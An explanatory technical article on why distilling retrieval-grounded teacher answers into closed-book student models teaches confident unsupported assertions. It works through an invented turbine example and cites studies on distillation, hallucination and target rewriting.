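# Training closed-book students to request retrieval instead of imitating document-grounded answers

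## What does it mean to train a student on answers taken from documents it never sees?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To turn a language model into an assistant, developers usually fine-tune it. They collect questions and the replies they want, called targets, and adjust the model's weights (also called parameters, the numbers that determine its output) until the targets become likely. Writing good targets by hand is slow, so developers often have another language model, the teacher, write them. The model being trained is the student.

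Suppose the teacher searches a collection of documents and answers from what it finds. The search probably improves the answer, but if the developer keeps only the question and the answer, the student learns to produce, from the question alone, content taken from documents it never saw. The student may store those facts in its weights, but it may also develop a habit of stating facts of that kind whether or not it knows them. One remedy is target rewriting, in which the developer replaces the teacher's answer before training with an admission of ignorance, a statement of uncertainty or a call to a search tool.

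### Targets and loss

Training goes token by token. Call the input x (the question, plus any standing instructions before it) and the target y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study of how fine-tuned models memorize planted secrets, write the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

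where θ stands for the weights and y₍<t₎ for the part of the target before position t. A term in this sum is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability, and each training step changes the weights so as to shrink the sum.

The sum covers only the target, so tokens in the input add nothing to the loss. The model still reads them, and they influence every prediction and therefore every change to the weights. Leaving tokens out of the loss while the model can still read them is called loss masking. Developers routinely mask the question, and they can also mask other text, such as search results that appear within an answer.

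Training a student model on targets produced by another model, the teacher, is called distillation. In its classical form, the teacher and student read the same input but have different weights. The teacher is typically larger or more capable, and the student learns to predict its outputs.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system picks passages from a document collection and inserts them into the prompt before the model answers. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts et al., 2020) gave the opposite condition its name, closed-book, by comparing models that answer questions without outside material to students taking a closed-book exam. A model's parametric knowledge is the facts it can produce under those conditions.

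### Context distillation

Context distillation is distillation from a teacher that has extra text in its prompt. It began as a way to save space. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) steered a model with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. This worked reasonably well, but the prompt took up space in the model's limited context window and required extra computation on every query.

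Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have done something different, and they give a neat illustration of why. Show a model the numbers 1 to 63 and it will expect 64. Fine-tune it on that same list and it will not open its next reply with 64, though it will catch on to the counting sooner. So they trained the model to behave, without the prompt, as it had behaved with the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

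Here C is the fixed context, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the model before training, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. On many, but not all, of the tests, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. Human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general method. The developer writes one template for the teacher's prompt and a sparser one for the student's. Both models start from identical weights, so any gain by the student must come from the difference between their prompts. In one experiment the teacher's prompt included a task description and worked examples, while the student received only the bare input. Across ten language tasks, the student's score on a measure of text overlap rose from 9.0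 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. They compare the process to typing a friend's phone number until it becomes automatic, but a phone number is a fact about one person, and most of what they distilled was general know-how.

That difference matters when the extra context is a document. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) describes this case with a question q and a document d, where the teacher's distribution over answers is P(y | d, q) and the student's is P(y | q). If the model's weights already contain the information in d that is relevant to q, the two distributions will be close and there is little to learn. Otherwise, training can close the gap only by putting that information into the weights.

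Whether a student can learn from answers taken from documents it never sees seems to depend on what kind of information the teacher had. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) cites a study of one variant, in which the student trains on its own outputs. This training worked when the teacher's extra information was a rule that applied across inputs, such as a system prompt, and failed when the information belonged to a single input, such as the answer to one problem. A student can learn to be polite and apply that to new questions, but it can't work out a test result from the wording of the question.

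### The Kestrel-4 turbine

In an invented example, a developer is preparing training data for an assistant, and one question is "What output did the Kestrel-4 turbine reach in trials?" The search system returns a test report that gives the figure as 41 megawatts. The teacher reads the report and writes, "The Kestrel-4 turbine reached 41 megawatts in trials." This is a document-grounded answer, and there is nothing wrong with it as an answer. The developer then saves the question as the input and the teacher's sentence as the target, but leaves out the report.

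Suppose a student that has never come across the turbine is trained on this pair and gives "41" a probability of one in a thousand. That token adds about 6.9 to the loss (the natural logarithm of 1,000). The unit is far easier to guess, so "megawatts", at a probability of 0.8, adds about 0.2. A good part of the weight update therefore comes from the one token the student had no way to predict. If the report had still been in the prompt, the student could have copied the figure, and the loss on that token would have been close to zero from the start.

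Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a very similar contrast. They put four-digit codes in the targets of fine-tuning examples and varied whether the input also contained the code. When it did, the models learned to copy the code and could still fail to recall it when it wasn't in the input, even after many repetitions in training. When the training input left the code out, later recall could become reliable. The Kestrel-4 pair without its report is an example of this second kind. The study's codes appeared in rewritten emails and similar material, so applying the result to facts in retrieved documents is an inference, though a short one.

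Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment closer to the turbine example in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*. They made up facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour", showed them only to the teacher, and trained a student that saw just the question. When the student trained on text written by the teacher (off-policy distillation), it learned the answers quickly, whether they were 4 or 32 tokens long. When it trained on its own attempts, with the teacher scoring each token (on-policy distillation), the longer answers took longer to learn. The student trained for up to 200 passes over the data, so each fact could be repeated far more often than in a typical fine-tuning set. Saving the teacher's sentence about the Kestrel-4 as a training target is also off-policy distillation.

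Target rewriting would replace that sentence with one of the following.

| Target | Text the student trains on | Where the figure 41 appears |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | The Kestrel-4 turbine reached 41 megawatts in trials. | In the target, with nothing in view to copy it from |
| Abstention | I don't know what output the Kestrel-4 reached in trials. | Nowhere |
| Stated uncertainty | I'm not sure. I have no reliable figure for the Kestrel-4, and anything I gave you would be a guess. | Nowhere |
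| Search call, result and answer | A query for "Kestrel-4 trial output"; the passage from the report; then: The Kestrel-4 turbine reached 41 megawatts in trials. | In the search result, then in the answer, where the student can copy it |

The wording of the uncertain reply matters. A hedged answer such as "I believe it was 41 megawatts, but I'm not certain" still has the figure in the target, and the student has nothing to copy it from. By the formula above, the student would be under the same sort of pressure to learn the number, along with the hedge.

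The search version is the only rewritten target in the table that still gets the user an answer. It is longer than the others, a trajectory made up of the query, the returned passage, the final reply and any reasoning in between. Developers commonly mask the returned passage from the training loss so that the student learns to write the query and use the result without learning to recite the report.

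### Absorption and unsupported assertion

Suppose the developer skips the rewriting and trains the student on the original pair. When someone later asks about the Kestrel-4, with no search tool available, the student replies "41 megawatts". This is knowledge absorption, in which a fact passes from the teacher's document into the student's parametric knowledge. Calling this a harm is slightly odd, because the reply is true.

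Now someone asks the student about the Kestrel-5, which appears nowhere in the training data, and it answers "38 megawatts" in the same assured tone. The student learned from the Kestrel-4 pair, and from thousands like it, to answer questions about turbines with a precise figure. This is unsupported assertion, and it does not depend on the student having stored any particular fact. The student might lose the 41-megawatt figure, which appeared once in training, and still answer in that tone.

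There is some evidence that a student can pick up a teacher's manner without the information behind it. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a teacher had an instruction for solving a task by fetching certain music recommendations, counting the artists and submitting the most frequent one. The student had to match the teacher without seeing the instruction. It learned the teacher's confident opening and decisive manner, but not which API to call, which field to filter by or what the count was. It also responded in this manner on new tasks for which nobody had written an instruction.

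*DAPD* (2026) uses a teacher that sees the reference answer to a problem. It defines "privilege illusion" as a student behaving as though it had such information when it doesn't. One of its measures counts "wrong claims", where the student asserts an unsupported answer and then builds a derivation as if it had known the answer all along. The illusion emerged as training went on, and performance declined.

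Neither experiment used retrieved documents. In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) did use them, on mathematics questions drawn from web text. A single model served as both tutor, which saw the document and the question, and student, which saw only the question. When they trained on all of the tutor's reasoning without filtering, the tutor's accuracy was high but the student's was much lower. They attribute the gap to reasoning that relies on the document without saying so. A tutor that makes a mistake partway through can reread the source, but a student that has learned to work the same way has no source to check. Their data pipeline had already removed reasoning that explicitly referred to the document, so deleting phrases like "according to the report" is unlikely to be enough, because an answer can depend on a document without mentioning it.

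The developer needs two separate checks, because a student can pass either one while failing the other. Asking for the Kestrel-4's output with search switched off tests whether the student has absorbed the figure. Asking about turbines that do not exist tests whether it makes claims without support.

### Why keep a fact out of the weights?

Many researchers want a model to absorb documents into its weights, and this is a harm only when it conflicts with some other aim. Padmanabhan and colleagues treat absorption as the goal because a model's knowledge otherwise stops at its training cut-off. *Doc-to-LoRA* turns a document into a small set of add-on weights so that the model can answer later questions without rereading it.

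The most common such aim is keeping facts up to date. If engineers retest the Kestrel-4 and it reaches 44 megawatts, someone can correct the report in a minute, but correcting a model's weights is harder. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-LMLM* that a model's facts are entangled with its representation of language, so changing or removing one typically takes further training, which often reduces general ability somewhat. They leave fact tokens out of the loss during initial training, and their model copies facts from an external store instead. An earlier design by Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, does the same.

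An outdated fact in a model's weights can also interfere with its use of a newer one, as when it has learned the figure 41 but the retrieved page gives 44. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models on text in which placeholders replaced the names of people, places and other entities, so that the models could learn very little about them. Given retrieved passages, these models used the evidence better than matched ordinary models. On one set of search-engine questions, they scored 44.9, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary models, and declined to answer 19% of the time, compared with 11%. The models in this comparison were small (1.7 billion parameters), and the intervention came far earlier than fine-tuning. The result therefore supports the motive for keeping facts outside the weights, but it is little evidence that rewriting targets is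 a good way to do so.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* that explicit knowledge, such as a document or a database entry, can carry its provenance, and that people can read, test and correct it one item at a time. Knowledge in weights offers these things weakly or not at all. Theirs is a position paper, but the example illustrates the difference in provenance. A student that finds the figure by search can attach the report to its answer, but it has no source to attach when it produces the same figure from its weights.

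The question is partly legal when the documents contain personal data. If the trial report names an engineer who was injured, a student that learns its contents may be able to repeat the name to anyone who asks. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to give it out. If someone could recover the data by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous under the opinion. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

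Dangerous knowledge is the hardest case. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology. Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the subject restored little of the missing knowledge. The models could still use the same information when it was in the prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it. Keeping a hazardous fact out of the weights therefore gives control over it to whoever runs the search tool. That is useful to a company that hosts its own model and can filter what the tool returns, but much less useful once the weights are public and anyone can connect their own search tool.

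None of these motives applies to every document. A developer whose sources are public, harmless and unlikely to change may not mind the student absorbing them, but that student would still make up figures for the Kestrel-5.

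## Why does the student learn to assert things it does not know?

The student answers "38 megawatts" for the Kestrel-5 because minimizing the loss trained it to guess, even though every target it trained on was accurate. If the teacher's answers depend on documents the student can't read, the student reaches the lowest loss by guessing in the teacher's confident wording.

### The best available student is an average

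*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) studies on-policy self-distillation, where a single model attempts problems as the student, then scores the attempts as the teacher with a reference solution in its prompt.

Let z be everything the student can read at a given point, meaning the question and the answer so far. Let R be the text that only the teacher has, and A the next token. The teacher's distribution q(· | z, R) changes with R, but the student has to settle on a single distribution p(· | z) whatever R contains. Write q̄ for the teacher's distribution averaged over all the texts that could accompany z. The student's expected loss then splits into two parts:

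$$\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\big[D_{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid z,R)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z)\big)\big] = D_{KL}\big(\bar q(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z)\big) + I(A;R\mid Z=z)$$

The first part is zero when the student's distribution equals the average, so the average is the best the student can do. The second part is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden text, which measures how much knowing the text helps, on average, to predict the token. The student's distribution p does not appear in this second part, so no change to the student can reduce it.

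The proof takes one step of algebra (multiply and divide by q̄ inside the logarithm, then separate the terms). The result also holds for ordinary fine-tuning on saved answers, where the expected loss has one more term, the teacher's own randomness, which the student can't affect either.

Suppose the student has learned from other turbines in the family that a Kestrel reaches 38, 41, 44 or 47 megawatts, with equal probability. The teacher has the trial report and always gives the figure in it. To keep the arithmetic simple, each complete answer counts as one token.

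| Figure in the hidden report | P(38) | P(41) | P(44) | P(47) | P("I don't know") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 44 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (the best student) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Whichever report the teacher has, the best student gives the right figure a probability of one in four. Its loss is log₂ 4, or 2 bits (about 1.39 with the natural logarithms used earlier), and further training can't lower it. When the student answers, it picks one of the four figures and is wrong three times in four.

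The last column matters most for target rewriting. The teacher never outputs "I don't know", whatever the report contains, so that answer has no probability in the average either. If the student gave it half its probability, only 12.5% would remain for each figure, and its loss would rise from 2 bits to 3. Training therefore makes the student less likely to abstain, even though a sensible person who hadn't seen the report would do so.

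The answer sounds assured because the student is uncertain about only one token, the number. "The Kestrel-5 reached" and "megawatts in trials" are the same under every report, so the student can learn them perfectly. Someone who inspected the probabilities for the number would see them split among four figures, but a user sees one figure in a confident sentence.

The formula also gives a reason to expect rewriting to help. If, whatever the report contained, the target were "I don't know" or a search for "Kestrel-5 trial output", the mutual information would be zero and the student could match its target exactly. Hossain and colleagues did not test this prediction, which is deduced from the formula.

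### When each question has one document

Averaging requires that several different documents could be paired with the same question, which is usually not the case in a real training set. The question about the Kestrel-4, for example, comes with one report, and the turbine's name is enough to identify it. Hossain and colleagues point out the same complication in their setting, where each problem has one reference solution and a capable enough student could in principle infer something about the solution from the problem.

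With one fixed document, the teacher always gives the same answer to a given question. The mutual information between document and answer, given that question, is therefore zero, and the student's loss on the question can fall to zero (or to the level set by the teacher's own randomness, if its wording varies). When the answer is a fact such as "41", which nothing in the question implies, the student can reach that minimum only by memorizing the fact.

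The size of each update shows how this happens. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, shows that the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for a token is proportional to p − q, the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the student gives 25% to each of four figures (38, 41, 44 and 47) and the target for one turbine is 41, training raises the score of "41" in proportion to 0.75 and lowers each of the others in proportion to 0.25. Training on three more turbines, with targets of 38, 44 and 47, does the same for their figures. The four updates cancel for every figure, since each gets one push of +0.75 and three of −0.25.

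A student that treated all turbine questions alike would stay at the average. But the questions contain different names, and a large network can link each push to the name it came with. The same pairs of name and push recur on the next pass through the data.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this account. It splits each update into a part that moves the student towards the average teacher and a part specific to the hidden text. Early in training, the first part dominates and the student improves quickly. As the student nears the average teacher, the first part shrinks but the text-specific part does not. The effects of the text-specific part cancel only on average, and in practice they accumulate until the weights encode links between questions and hidden texts. *DemoPSD* (2026) adopts this account and argues that the teacher's distribution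 is not always a suitable target.

Yang and colleagues say that the student can never eliminate the remaining loss. That is true if each question could have come with several hidden texts, which they argue is the right assumption because the student can't tell which text the teacher has. On a fixed training set, though, a student can eliminate the loss by memorizing, which is the leakage they warn about.

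The same objective thus teaches the student both to absorb knowledge and to assert things it does not know. It lowers its loss on the Kestrel-4 by storing the figure. When it has stored nothing, as with the Kestrel-5, it falls back on the average of confident answers.

### Earlier forms of the argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument without the mathematics in a 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT". The Decoder reported that his example was a training question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, paired with the correct answer, "Solo". Training on this pair teaches a model to say what it knows if it already knows about the film, and to answer anyway if it doesn't. The target is correct in both cases, and the people who write targets usually can't tell what the model knows.

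Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT knows more than they do. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists overconfident hallucination among the failures of distillation between models of different sizes. Hidden documents are therefore not the only cause of unsupported assertions, but they probably make the problem worse, because a teacher with a search engine can state facts that are in neither model's weights.

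The averaging result predates its use on language models. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved a version for agents that learn to act by copying an expert. They called the difference between the expert's behaviour and the copy's the "imitation gap". In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there, but the student sees only the few squares around it. By copying the expert, the student learns to step left or right with equal probability until it happens to come near an end. It would do better to pick an end, walk there, and turn back if the goal is missing.

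Their other example is closer to the turbine. An agent faces four doors. Door 1 always gives a reward of 1, but the agent must find its code by trial and error. One of the other three doors gives a reward of 2, the other two give a penalty of 2, and the good door changes from round to round. The expert knows which door is good and opens it. The student copies the expert without knowing which door is good, so it opens one of those three at random and averages −0.67. It would do better at door 1, but the expert never opens that door, so the student has no example to learn from.

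The Kestrel data has the same gap. The developer kept the teacher's answer but threw away the search that produced it, so the student never sees the one action that would help it. The gap is not always easy to repair afterwards. Weihs and colleagues note that in the door example, an agent that starts by imitating and then learns from rewards does worse than one that never imitated, because it must first unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

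*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) examines what a model predicts after it guesses. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew. When the model has to choose, it picks each box with probability one half, which is reasonable. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the opened box always held the prize in the records.

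Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. To fix this, they distinguish between observing the expert choose a and choosing a oneself without knowing what the expert knows, written do(a). The chance of a prize is 1 given a and one half given do(a).

A language model reads its own earlier words as it writes the next ones, so it can make the same mistake. Once the student has guessed "38 megawatts", the most likely continuation is what the teacher would write after reading 38 in a report, perhaps that the Kestrel-5 fell 3 megawatts short of the Kestrel-4. Averaging explains the initial guess, and Ortega and colleagues' argument explains why the student may then build on it instead of correcting it.

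### Biographies from retrieved pages

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the turbine case, a pilot study in *FLAME* with Llama-2 7B, a small model that is now several generations old. They had it write biographies of 500 people, sometimes from memory and sometimes with documents from a retrieval system, and fine-tuned the same model on the results. They then tested it without retrieval on 183 people. The teacher and student started with the same weights, so the teacher's only advantage was its documents.

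The table reports FActScore, an automated measure that breaks a text into short factual claims and checks how many are accurate. The models in the last two rows were trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

| Llama-2 7B | Score | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
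| No fine-tuning, with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training: its own more factual biographies over its less factual ones | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference training: retrieval-backed biographies over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval made the teacher much more accurate, but its biographies were worse training material than the model's own. With ordinary fine-tuning, the difference is only 2.2 points, which is weak evidence with 183 people. Still, as the theory predicts, the two fine-tuned models got almost the same number of facts right, but the one that imitated retrieval-backed text added about two more false ones.

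Preference training had a far larger effect, taking the score down to 23.5. The retrieval-backed biographies contained about 34 factual claims each, and the untuned model's about 36. After preference training towards the retrieval-backed text, the model produced nearly 48, but fewer were correct (12.7, against 14.4 for the untuned model), so the whole increase consisted of false claims. One plausible reason is that the preferred and rejected texts differed mainly in the information supplied by the documents, so training most strongly reinforced the content the student had no means of reproducing.

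Lin and colleagues give a similar but more cautious explanation. They say the retrieval-backed answers probably contained information unknown to the model, and that training on them encouraged it to produce unfamiliar claims. Their remedy was to train on the model's own answers when a question called for facts. The pilot did not isolate the effect of what the student knew, so differences in style could explain part of the result.

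### Hidden solutions in mathematics

The 2026 experiments show more about how the problem develops, but their setup is less like retrieval. Most of them use mathematics problems, and the hidden text is a worked solution rather than a retrieved document. A student can sometimes derive such a solution on its own.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much of the teacher's advantage came from the hidden text. They cut off a student's attempts partway through and let the model continue, with or without the reference solution. The table shows how often a 1.7-billion-parameter model's continuations reached the correct answer.

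| What the model had in view | Attempts that had originally failed | Attempts that had originally succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 77% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 91% |
| Nothing extra | 37% | 95% |

The teacher's large lead on the failed attempts came from the content of the solution, since an unrelated solution didn't help. At 4 billion parameters the lead shrank, with the teacher at 67% and the student at 50%, because the larger student could solve more problems unaided. There is less reason to expect size to help with retrieved facts, because a larger model may have learned more of them but can't derive a figure it has never seen.

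Yang and colleagues tested the claim that some loss is irreducible. When the teacher was a separate model that read the same input as the student, the difference between their distributions shrank steadily. When the teacher was the same model given a solution the student couldn't see, the difference dropped for a few steps and then levelled off near where it had started. The student also began to cite the solution it hadn't been shown. In one answer, about whether a sample mean was close enough to a population mean, it wrote that the answer in the "reference solution" was no, and began to express doubt about its own calculation. Such references became more frequent throughout the 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

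They also compared different ways of passing on the teacher's probabilities. Leakage was worst when the student trained only on the teacher's most likely token. Of the versions they tried, this is the closest to fine-tuning on a saved answer, which also gives the student one token at each position instead of the full distribution. The match isn't exact, because their student was continuing its own text instead of the teacher's.

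The term "privilege illusion" comes from *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides a teacher's advantage into a capability gap, which the student can close by learning, and an information gap, where the student can only mimic the teacher. In its experiments, when only the teacher or only the student received hints, performance improved slightly at first and then declined. Giving hints to both produced smaller gains than ordinary distillation without hints.

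*DAPD* counts unsupported assertions most directly. Across five sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the rate of wrong claims rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers during self-distillation. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. On one problem whose correct answer was 127, the student derived the square root of a negative number and wrote that it was stuck and had to give up. It then claimed to recall that the answer was "likely 36/7", although it had nothing to recall, and submitted 43, the sum of 36 and 7.

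To test the cause, the experimenters left the teacher unchanged and included the full text of the answer the student was predicting in its training prompt. This gave the student roughly the same information as the teacher, which sees a reference solution. Late in training, the student made 45% fewer wrong claims than under ordinary self-distillation, and its accuracy was 6.2 points higher. DAPD's complete method, which adds further training terms, reduced wrong claims by 73%.

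This is good evidence that the mismatch in information matters. It is not quite conclusive, because the change also meant that training no longer acted directly on how the student behaves without the extra text, and that alone might have reduced the drift. The increase in wrong claims, 24 in 10,000 answers, is also too small to explain a 6-point drop in accuracy by itself, so most of the drop must have come from something else.

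The studies disagree about whether such training makes a student more or less certain. The averaging result implies that the student's distribution should be at least as spread out as the teacher's is on average. Hossain and colleagues' results with a 1.7-billion-parameter model are consistent with this. Entropy, a measure of that spread, was 0.70 under standard self-distillation but 0.49 when training used mostly attempts that ended in a correct answer. Yu and colleagues, however, saw entropy collapse when only one side had the hints.

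The choice of loss may explain the difference. The averaging result applies to a loss that makes the student cover everything the teacher might say. Many on-policy methods reverse the two distributions in the formula, and Robert and Qader explain that this pushes the student to settle on a single option. Even the loss that Hossain and colleagues used in training caps each token's contribution, so they warn that their theorem does not describe that loss exactly. For the Kestrel-5, a student that settled on one answer might say "38 megawatts" every time instead of one time in four, but it would be no more accurate because it still could not know the true figure.

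### How words of doubt disappear

A teacher that can see the answer also writes in a different style, which the student copies. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in style by counting ten words that often mark doubt or rechecking: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems it solved only some of the time, and varied what else was in the prompt.

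| Extra text in the prompt | Average score | Tokens per answer | Marker words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the answers being shorter, but the markers still fell sharply per thousand tokens, from about 14 to about 5. An answer that the model had written from the full solution produced most of the effect, even when the solution itself was not in the prompt.

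The next experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on saved answers, as in the turbine example. Kim and colleagues built two training sets of 800 correct answers each. The model wrote one set unaided and the other with the full solution in view. They then tested the fine-tuned models without showing them any solutions.

| Test | Before training | After training on unaided answers | After training on solution-guided answers |
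|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME25 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC23 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

AIME24, a 2024 American mathematics competition, has only thirty questions. Robert and Qader caution that scores on tests of this kind can differ by up to 15 points between two random seeds. A fall of about 35 points is well beyond that, and the other three tests show the same pattern. The student's scores fell even though its targets were correct, because those targets depended on a solution it would not have.

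The comparison can't show how much of the damage came from losing expressions of doubt, because the solution-guided answers were also about a sixth as long. The student therefore had fewer examples of working through a problem and recovering from errors.

Robert and Qader draw on other work for a token-level explanation. Each token's training signal depends on how much more likely the hidden text makes it. When the hidden text is a solution, it makes the solution's steps and results more likely. It makes "wait" and "maybe" less likely, because a model that already has the answer has little reason to hesitate. Training therefore teaches the student to produce the solution's content and to hesitate less. If the hidden text were a trial report, training would presumably also discourage hedges such as "I think it was around 40".

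The effect also depends on the student. Robert and Qader describe experiments in which the same kind of hidden information reduced reasoning models' accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models tuned only to follow instructions. A one-sentence answer about a turbine contains few expressions of doubt for training to remove, so the bigger problem is likely to be the student confidently guessing the number.

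## How much of the documents' content does plain imitation store in the weights?

A student trained on unfamiliar answers for a few passes usually stores only a small share of them. After dozens of passes, it stores nearly all of them but gets some questions wrong that it could answer before. The best evidence comes from short factual questions, where researchers could check beforehand which answers the student lacked.

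### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Much of the later work builds on the experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used no retrieved documents, but a question paired with an answer the model hasn't learned puts the student in the same position as the Kestrel-4 pair does, because the fact appears only in the target.

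Their questions came from a public database of facts, for example "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". Before any training, they tested a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, on every question, using ten prompts per question, each with four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness. They classified each question by its 170 answers.

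| Class | Result before training | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most likely answer is correct with all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most likely answer is correct with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The most likely answer is never correct, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% |

The question "Where is Benedict located?" was classed as Unknown. The correct answer was Hubbard County, but the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The model does seem not to have known the facts in this class, because no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

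Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 pairs each and varied the share of Unknown pairs from none to all. Because more Unknown pairs meant fewer Known ones, they also trained on versions with the Unknown pairs removed. The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training pairs, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

### Slow to learn, and costly once learned

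The model learned Unknown pairs much more slowly than Known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model could reproduce most of the Known answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce all of them.

At the peak, removing the Unknown pairs barely changed test accuracy, but they did harm with further training. When half the pairs were Unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all were Unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Long training alone was not enough to cause these drops, since a model trained only on MaybeKnown pairs went from 43.6% to 43.2%.

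Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results from all their mixtures, measured after each pass:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown pairs the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the training set. Learning Unknown pairs equal to a tenth of the training set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The linear fit accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

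They used one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in three others. In their main example, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown pairs. The model learned about 95% of the Unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Without the Unknown pairs, that accuracy finished at 96%. Training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset in which facts appear only incidentally, reduced accuracy on known facts less, from 82.0% to 79.5%.

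In both studies, "hallucination" means a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. This is a third kind of harm, separate from absorbing the Kestrel-4's output and inventing the Kestrel-5's.

Because students store facts slowly at first, a developer who trains on rewritten targets for two passes and finds few of the documents' facts in the student can't tell whether the rewriting had any effect. A student trained on the original answers for the same number of passes might have stored just as few, so a fair test needs to include one.

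### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to give answers that its prior knowledge doesn't support. In their data, learning unknown answers to questions like "Where is X located?" also lowered accuracy on seemingly unrelated ones like "Who founded Y?". Schulman's argument is the same, and it predicts that any unknown fact should do about the same damage.

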